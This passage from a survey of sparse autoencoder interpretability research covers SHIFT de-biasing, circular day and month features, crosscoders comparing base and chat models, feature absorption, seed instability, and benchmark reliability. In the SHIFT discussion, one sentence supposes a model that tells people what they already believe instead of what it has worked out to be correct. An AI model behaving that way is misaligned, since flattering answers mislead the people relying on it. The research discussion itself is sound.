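This looked like good evidence that SAEs were useful in practice, but a later forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that a much simpler method does about as well. The simpler method is to delete gendered pronouns and titles from the biased biographies and train a classifier on the remaining text. The table compares the results on the balanced set. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

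| Method | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT without further training | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words, layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |
| Deleting gendered words, layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

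Concept bottleneck probing is an existing method that classifies a text only by how closely the model's activations match a list of chosen concepts.

Marks and colleagues trained their classifier on layer 4, where deleting words does worse than SHIFT. Deleting words matches SHIFT only at layer 1, and choosing that layer because it scored best on the balanced set would mean using labels that the task is supposed to withhold. Still, deleting words removes most of the bias at either layer and doesn't need an SAE.

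The post also examines which latents mattered most. Ten of the 55 came from the SAE at the start of the model, where each activation is still just a stored vector for one token. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, with 72.3% for the worst group. Removing the other 45 gave 84%, but only 58.5% for the worst group. SHIFT may therefore have succeeded here largely by doing the same thing as deleting words.

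Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. But he thought the basic argument for the method still stood. Sometimes you know that a model relies on the wrong cue but can't collect labelled examples that separate it from the right one. For example, a model might tell people what they already believe instead of what it has worked out to be correct. It is hard to tell which it is doing from its answers alone, and there are no particular words to delete. SHIFT only requires someone to recognise the relevant latents, and the only other technique Marks knew of that could work under those conditions was concept bottleneck networks.

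Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The biographies can't resolve this doubt, because the words are easy to find and delete there. Karvonen and colleagues later included an automated version of SHIFT in SAEBench, but according to the forum post, follow-up studies still used fairly artificial tasks.

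### Days and months on a circle

The work described so far treats a feature as a single direction whose strength is a single number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024), Josh Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for features that need two or more numbers. They used the SAEs that Joseph Bloom had released for GPT-2 small and trained their own for Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

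If a model represents the days of the week as seven points around a circle, an SAE could rebuild each point from two latents, but it would often need both at once. The sparsity penalty instead favours many latents that each cover a small part of the circle. These latents have similar directions, so researchers grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results.

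In GPT-2 small, researchers found days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They needed to rule out that each circle was just two ordinary features plotted together. Latitude and longitude, for example, can vary independently, so they could be two separate features. The researchers called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift could split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. When they ranked about 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by approximate measures of this property, the circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

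To see whether models use the circles, they gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did about as badly as guessing, even though it has the circles. Finding a structure in a model therefore doesn't show that the model can use it for this task.

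For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations on the day or month token. They moved the point for one day to the position of another and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the circle they had found with the SAE was slightly less effective than the fitted one, but it still worked in layer 6, where the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

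In another test with Mistral 7B, the activation for "very early on Monday" was shifted around the circle towards Sunday, and the one for "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. The model represented these times at points between the days, which seven separate directions would not explain.

These results rule out the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They are compatible with a weaker version of superposition, in which an activation is a sum of vectors from small subspaces of one or more dimensions. A single latent can also be the wrong thing to interpret, since a latent for one day is only part of a structure that represents all seven. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they didn't know whether such features are rare or their search had missed them.

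### Comparing a base model with its chat version

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further. To study what this changes, Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same token and encodes them as one set of latent values z, but it has a separate decoder for each model:

x̂_base = W_base z + b_base

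x̂_chat = W_chat z + b_chat

Each latent therefore has two directions. If its direction for the base model has length zero, the latent contributes nothing to that model's reconstruction. Researchers called such latents chat-only and took them to be concepts the model had learned during chat training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, checked this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas did the work through MATS, supervised by Nanda. They counted a latent as chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Their first crosscoder, trained with the standard penalty, had 3,176 of these, and most turned out not to be specific to the chat model. They identified two causes in the penalty, which for each latent is

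λz(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The first is shrinkage, which the standard SAE penalty also causes. Suppose a latent has the value 1, the penalty weight λ is 0.4, and the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. The penalty shortens each direction by up to 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent looks chat-only, although the base model has the feature too.

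The second cause is that the penalty is no lower for one shared latent than for two separate ones. With the same λ and directions of length 1, the penalty for a shared latent with the value 1 is 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that represent the same concept add 0.4 each, which also totals 0.8. The researchers found such pairs, with identical directions.

To find out which latents were affected, they took the chat direction of each apparently chat-only latent, calculated how much of it best fits the base model's activations, and divided that by the amount that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They also computed the ratio separately for the base model's reconstruction error, where a high ratio points to shrinkage, and for its reconstruction, where a high ratio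 points to a duplicate latent.

BatchTopK, an SAE design that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published in 2024, largely solved both problems. It doesn't penalise the length of the directions, and two latents for one concept count as two towards its limit on active latents. With BatchTopK, most chat-only latents passed the test.

The researchers also measured how much these latents contribute to the chat model's behaviour. They added chosen latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. They ranked the latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder by how chat-specific they looked, took the top 3,176, and split them in half by that ranking. Over the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the models and the other half closed 6%. In the original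 crosscoder, the same ranking did not predict which latents mattered.

Using all the latents, the two crosscoders did almost equally well, closing 78% of the gap on those early tokens and 59% over whole answers. BatchTopK mainly showed more accurately which latents belonged to which model, and did not capture more of what chat training had changed. Over whole answers, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the latents did.

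With the better crosscoder, the team also found chat-only latents in Gemma that responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The team then replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone, without using the crosscoder. This reproduced the chat model's behaviour at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did, so these few tokens account for much of that behaviour. A crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations, so a chat-only latent may represent either.

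### Checking and describing whole dictionaries

These studies examined at most a few thousand latents closely, and had no list of true features to compare them with. Board-game models come closer to allowing that comparison, because the researcher knows the position after every move. In 2024, Adam Karvonen, who later worked on SAEBench, and several co-authors trained SAEs on models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. They looked for latents that matched facts such as a knight standing on a particular square. This method tests a dictionary only against the known facts that someone has chosen to include, and a language model may represent the world very differently.

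For language models, newcomers more often relied on automated interpretation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a free tool for this at EleutherAI, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), and Minder and Dumas's team also used it. The tool gives Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, 40 short passages that activate a latent and prompts it to describe the latent. Descriptions based only on the passages with the strongest activations tend to be precise but miss what activates the latent more weakly, while those based on passages spread evenly across all activation strengths can be too vague to be useful.

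Earlier scoring methods asked a language model to predict how active a latent would be on every token, which is expensive. Paulo and colleagues argued that it matters more to know whether a latent is active at all, since each one is inactive on almost all text. They offered five cheaper tests:

- Detection asks a language model whether a whole passage activates the latent.
- Fuzzing marks some tokens and asks whether they are the ones that activate it.
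- Surprisal checks whether the description makes the right passages easier to predict.
- Embedding turns the description and the passages into vectors and compares them.
- Intervention changes the latent's value while the model writes, then checks whether the description fits the new text better.

The last test can help with latents that are easier to understand by their effects. One latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description.

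Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million latents would cost $200, but scoring the descriptions can cost much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports using the tool on 540 latents and spending about $5 on descriptions and $45 on detection and fuzzing scores. At that rate, scoring a million latents would cost about $83,000, so a newcomer could afford to describe a large dictionary but not to check all the descriptions this way.

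The number of latents that activate, and so can be described, depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues tested SAEs with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B on a sample of 10 million tokens. With passages of 256 tokens, an average of 15% of the latents never activated. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, only 5% stayed inactive. The share fell to 1% when they used 256-token passages from text more like the SAEs' training data.

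## Do the latents correspond to anything in the model?

A latent that fires on legal terms might match something the language model uses, or it might reflect only the text, because legal terms tend to appear together whatever the model does with them. Early in the rush, a reader told Joseph Bloom that the second possibility was the most obvious way SAEs could fail, and asked how anyone would notice.

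Bloom wanted more tests like the one Anthropic ran on a model with shuffled weights, to identify kinds of latents that never appear in SAEs for random models. But a language model can be expected to learn the structure of its text, so he wasn't sure what observation would separate structure the model uses from structure that only the SAE picked up. He also thought it reasonable to suspect that the sparsity penalty makes latents combine several of the model's features, though he was unsure what that meant in practice.

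### Split latents and absorbed latents

The suspicion about the penalty was easier to test. Researchers already knew that the latents depend on the size of the dictionary. In what is called feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Anthropic's three latents for base64, for example, correspond to a single latent in a smaller dictionary.

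David Chanin, Bloom and four co-authors measured splitting in the Gemma Scope SAEs in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They tested for the first letter of a word because anyone can check the right answer. They trained k-sparse probes to detect each letter and measured the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms. If allowing one more latent raised the score by more than a set threshold, they counted the letter as split. The score jumped for L when the probe could use two latents instead of one, but it hardly changed for N, so one latent detected N almost as well as two. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

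If a feature splits into two latents, you can use both. Feature absorption is harder to handle. A latent may fire on most words that start with S but not on a few, such as "short", because a latent for that word represents its first letter instead. Someone who reads the passages that activate the general latent will label it "starts with S" and won't see the exceptions.

The sparsity penalty favours this behaviour. Suppose the activation on "short" is s + w, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. If the SAE has one latent for each direction, both latents have the value 1 and the penalty is 2λ. The SAE can instead set the decoder column for the "short" latent to (s + w)/√2. That latent then reconstructs the activation exactly on its own, with a value of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

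The general latent must then stay off on "short", and the encoder can do this with the row s − w. The score is still 1 on other S words, but it is 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The reconstruction gets no worse, because "short" always starts with S. If w sometimes appeared without s, the merged latent would add a false s each time. Absorption is therefore most likely where a specific case always implies the general one. A latent for deception could in principle stay off on a common kind of deception that has its own latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues note in their survey that an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent.

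To measure absorption, Chanin and his co-authors first found all the latents that each letter had split into, so that they wouldn't count ordinary splitting as absorption. They then looked for words where those latents stayed off and a more specific latent represented the letter instead. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates of absorption.

Even Matryoshka SAEs absorb some features. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored them out of 100, with higher scores meaning less absorption. With an L0 of 20, the scores were 86.1 on Pythia-160M and 90.8 on Gemma 2 2B. With an L0 of 160, they rose to 97.4 and 99.2. Wider dictionaries would probably score lower.

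The same team replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before passing the text to the language model, to break up words that usually occur together. At an L0 of 20, this raised the scores to 88.5 and 94.6. On Gemma, it made absorption slightly worse at an L0 of 80 or 160. The gains may be modest because masking can't separate a word from its own first letter.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If latents split and absorb one another as the dictionary grows, it isn't obvious which size is right. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made this hope precise by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique (no other set would do), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

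A method called stitching was used to test completeness. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so you can add a latent from one SAE to another and measure how the error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the second SAE lacked. If it rises, the second SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

They did this with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and with two of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns. For the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, adding a latent from the larger one to the smaller one usually lowered the reconstruction error if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. Latents above that threshold replaced their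 counterparts in the smaller dictionary. By adding some latents and swapping others, they moved in stages from 768 latents to 12,288, and on average the reconstruction improved at every step.

The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. Part of a small SAE's reconstruction error is information for which it has no latent, and the rest includes slightly wrong values and directions, so researchers can't treat the error as harmless noise. This fits the circuit experiments on Pythia-70M, where removing the error terms for the residual stream did serious damage. Stitching can't show how much of the largest dictionary's error is missing information, because that would require a larger dictionary for comparison.

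A larger dictionary can instead combine features that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine could learn one for each combination and use only one for a blue square, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The nine latents reconstruct everything well, but none of them matches a single feature of the model. Leask and his co-authors found signs of this in real dictionaries, where some latents in a large SAE each closely resembled several latents in a smaller one.

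To break up such compounds, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first, treating each column as if it were an activation. The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Einstein into a sum of entries for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Its entries also resembled the latents of smaller ordinary SAEs.

So small dictionaries aren't complete, and the latents in large ones often aren't atomic. The evidence on atomicity is less direct, because a meta-SAE also has a sparsity penalty and will fit sparse sums to whatever vectors it receives. A model could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to the directions for scientists and Germany, and a meta-SAE might still break it into those parts.

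Leask and colleagues recommended trying several SAE sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They didn't conclude that SAEs are useless, but they weren't sure that canonical units exist. Their advice is sensible for exploring a model but poorly suited to enumerative safety.

### Different random seeds

SAEs can learn different latents even when their dictionaries are the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the neurons in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

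The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so the two researchers first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

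Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. The trend suggested that some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained.

Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher-scoring descriptions on average, but some that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss concepts that another run would have found, and can't tell from the first SAE that they are missing.

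The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active, and it rose with longer training. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the differences between seeds, since letting more latents fire reduces absorption but also reduced the overlap. Standard and Gated SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of latents recurred, but they used standard SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

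Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Another team had used those SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and the shared seed may partly explain why the matching worked. Newcomers who relied on Gemma Scope could easily have mistaken an effect of the seed for a property of the model.

An overlap of 42% is still far more than chance would produce. If the directions were random, the closest of 32,768 to any given latent would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.2 in 768 dimensions. When two runs learn thousands of matching latents, something in the activations must be causing the match.

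*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) extends this reply. It estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

They also suggest that some latents may be unstable because two runs find the same small subspace but divide it up differently. Suppose a model stores something in a plane. One SAE may cover the plane with two perpendicular latents, while another uses the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Each latent then has a similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest counterpart, barely enough to count as shared. With four perpendicular latents in a four-dimensional subspace, a rotation can leave every latent with a similarity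 of at most 0.5 to any counterpart. The two SAEs would then have no latents counted as shared, although both had found the same subspace. Structures like the circles for days and months in GPT-2 could produce this effect.

This supports much of the claim that SAEs find something real, but for groups of latents rather than individual ones. People label and steer latents one at a time, so disagreement between runs still matters for those uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar behaviour from two SAEs doesn't guarantee that they learned the same latents. Agreement between runs is also limited evidence, because two runs can make the same mistake.

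Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. More than one decomposition can be useful, just as sorting a library by subject or by period can help people find books. But researchers who need to know which decomposition the model itself uses can't tell from usefulness alone.

### Transformers with random weights

Bloom had hoped for more experiments on random models, and in January 2025 a team at the University of Bristol released a large one. They first called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which identifies the metrics as the problem.

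They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained weights with three random versions:

- random noise in place of every weight, with the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the stored vectors with which the model first represents each token)
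- the model as it was before any training

As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated. They took 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions with fuzzing, the test based on marked tokens.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained and random versions. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower, which fits Anthropic's experience with its one-layer model.

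A random network can produce interpretable latents because it passes on structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z has only a few non-zero entries, which might mark the word present. A layer that multiplies by random weights W produces Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the few active entries. In experiments on artificial data and word vectors, the Bristol team found some evidence that random networks can also make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect explains the results on transformers.

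Simple latents are also easy to describe. The team measured simplicity by the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only one or two tokens and high if it responds to many. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as you'd expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise. The SAEs had learned different kinds of latents from the trained and random models, but the usual scores didn't reflect the difference.

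This is good support for the reply that weak scoring explains the result. Heap and colleagues make the same point, and say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. In the earlier work on chess, where researchers could check latents against the position on the board, SAEs recovered far more from a trained model than from a random one. But the experiment does rule out using a high average description score as proof that an SAE has found something the model learned.

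### Known features and partly random SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew, and on real models, where they made parts of the SAE random.

Shi and colleagues describe the version of the artificial data in which all 3,200 features were equally common. A more realistic version also had about 20 features active at a time, but the rarest appeared about once in 316,000 samples and the most common about once in 16. The team tested four SAE designs on it, giving each SAE exactly the right number of latents and the right L0. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

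These two figures are compatible because the features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A short calculation shows that the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active. An SAE that learns only those can explain more than half the variance, and rough mixtures of directions can cover some of the rest. Explained variance is therefore a poor measure of whether an SAE has learned the rare features, which might include the ones that matter most for safety.

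Unlike these artificial features, real features aren't independent, and nobody knows whether 32 features per dimension is realistic. But recovery was possible with this kind of data, since TopK found nearly all the features when they were equally common. The ranking also held on a separate artificial dataset with correlated, hierarchical features. TopK's success on artificial data seems at odds with its inconsistency between seeds on real models, and the team found that its advantage didn't carry over to real activations.

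For the real models, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in the normal way, then trained three kinds of partly random SAE for comparison. In the first, the decoder columns stayed at random directions throughout. In the second, each column could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. In the third, the encoder rows stayed random, and training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

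| SAE | Explained variance | Probe with 1 latent | Probe with 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In causal editing, the researchers take a statement such as "Paris is in France", replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. In a separate test of descriptions, the SAE with the nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

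The abstract's claim that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones is too strong. Its figures come from whichever partly random SAE did best on each measure, and no single one matched the trained SAEs on all of them. Across the two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probes in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30.

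The SAEs with a fixed or nearly fixed decoder are also less random than they sound. Their encoders could still learn when each latent should fire, and probes and descriptions depend on that. A fixed encoder is a fairer test of those two measures, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents having description scores above 0.7. In a nearly fixed decoder, a column that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to it, which leaves a lot of room in 2,304 dimensions. But a stricter limit of 0.95 lowered the probing and editing scores only slightly.

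Even with these reservations, random parts should have lowered the scores more if the measures tracked whether an SAE had found real features. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a given concept by chance, and the probe picks the best match. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Even a successful edit wouldn't settle whether a latent corresponds to anything in the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others, in which direction a tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while direction b affects the output but normally stays at zero. If a has the value 1 in a text with the concept and 0 in a text without it, copying the activity along (a + b)/√2 from the first text to the second adds ½a + ½b. This makes b nonzero, so the output changes through a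 route the model never uses on its own.

### Whether the benchmarks can tell

Weak measures may explain some of these results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin (2026) checked six of SAEBench's measures to find out which are weak. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked how the scores changed as an SAE trained, and compared some of them with the truth on artificial data.

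Two of the measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal is SAEBench's automated version of SHIFT, the method for removing a bias from a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and checks that other probes still work. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better.

Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true features of artificial data, but it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. Scores on that measure correlated with true quality at +0.65 when the test switched off 10 latents, but at −0.64 when it switched off 500. Targeted probe perturbation scores barely correlated with true quality at the test's usual setting. Chanin advises against using either measure. The gains that Narayanaswamy's team reported on these two measures are therefore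 weak evidence of better SAEs, though their absorption scores come from a different test.

Sparse probing correlated better with true quality, at between 0.49 and 0.76 for single features that the SAE had room to learn. But when a probe could use 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check description scores or causal editing this way, because artificial data contains no language.

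Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the four with any confidence, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different SAE came first for each seed. Many of the new designs of 2024 and 2025 were supported by differences about this small. Reconstruction separated the four SAEs most clearly, but Korznikov's SAEs scored well on reconstruction while missing more than 90% of the features.

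The audit also affects the comparison between fully trained and partly random SAEs. On a Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin found that two single runs of the single-latent probing test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the one with a fixed decoder was 0.03. Korznikov's team averaged over three seeds, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the test could still easily miss a real advantage. A newer version uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect a difference of 0.004, so it would be a much harder test for the partly random SAEs.

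## Tests against simpler methods

Researchers had no list of a model's true features, so they couldn't check directly whether SAE latents matched them. Instead, they began testing whether latents were useful for downstream tasks, which can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting a dangerous request or making a model answer in French. They compared the results with baselines, meaning simpler or established methods for the same task.

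Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that if SAEs help people understand models, they should improve performance on some real task where success is hard to fake. They list three promising results of this kind, each from a study of a single example, and two failures. The team admits that even a dictionary of the model's true features might add little if a simple method already does the task well, which makes a failure harder to interpret than a success.

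### The eight measures in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to judge SAEs by properties that their users care about. They collected eight measures in SAEBench:

| Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The language model still predicts text well from the SAE's reconstructions |
| Automated interpretation | A language model can tell from a description which passages activate a latent |
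| Sparse probing | One or a few latents identify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | General latents stay active on specific cases |
| Causal editing | Swapping latent values changes one fact about a city or person but not others |
| Unlearning | Suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
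| Targeted probe perturbation | Switching off the latents for one concept harms only the probe for that concept |

Spurious correlation removal automates SHIFT, in which a person judges each latent. The test switches off a fixed number of latents, usually 20, and measures how much better the biased classifier then identifies the profession. This takes about six minutes per SAE. But the test needs labelled data, and SHIFT was meant for cases where nobody can collect the right labels.

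The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, with fewer than 100 latents active per token, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best and Matryoshka came fifth. But at typical levels of sparsity, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures. Chanin's audit later found two of those five unreliable. The other three were absorption, sparse probing and causal editing.

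The original ReLU design was the worst at reconstruction. But with more than 200 latents active, its widest version did best of all when a probe could use only one latent. Wider dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and description scores but also increased absorption. A researcher who chose an SAE only by reconstruction and sparsity could easily pick one poorly suited to the task.

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. The SAEs beat probes limited to a few of the numbers in the residual stream, but that is a weak baseline because those numbers have no individual meaning. On several tasks, other baselines did better than the SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues kept these tasks anyway, to cover a range of uses.

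### Probes on 113 datasets

SAEs should help with probing when one latent already tracks a concept, because finding that latent should take fewer examples than fitting a weight to every number in the activation. In a small test in the forum post *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, classifiers trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones did worse on the SAE's latents than on the original activations, for both Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The researcher wasn't sure why and wondered whether there was a mistake in the code.

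In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues published a much larger test, with 113 datasets that each ask a yes-or-no question. Some are easy, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The team mainly used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. They trained each SAE probe in three steps:

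1. Run the language model on each text and save the activation for the last token. For Gemma, they used layer 20, where the baselines did best.
2. Encode the activations with the SAE, and keep the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples.
3. Train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those latents.

The baselines used the original activations and were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The team tuned each baseline and scored every probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

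Picking the winner on each dataset by its test score could easily have suggested a false advantage for SAEs, because there were six SAE probes (three dictionary sizes, each with two numbers of latents) and five baselines. If all eleven were equally good, an SAE probe would still come first on about 55% of the datasets by chance.

The team instead simulated someone who has several methods and must choose one before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method that scored best on separate validation data and recorded its test score, once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores is what SAEs add for someone who already has the other methods. The team called this the "quiver of arrows" approach, with each method as an arrow.

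With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because the method that does best on the validation data sometimes does worse than another method on the test data.

SAEs seemed more likely to help when the training data were poor, so the team tried four harder conditions:

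| Condition | What the team changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts from 8 datasets translated or otherwise altered | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

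SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of the four conditions, and under covariate shift they often did worse than logistic regression. The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data didn't resemble the test data and couldn't guide the choice of method.

The "living room" dataset shows one way this happens. A latent that responded to the phrase had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on English and not active at all on French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate that its activity depended on the language. The team also tried removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant, but this helped on only two datasets, raising the AUC by just 0.02 and 0.05.

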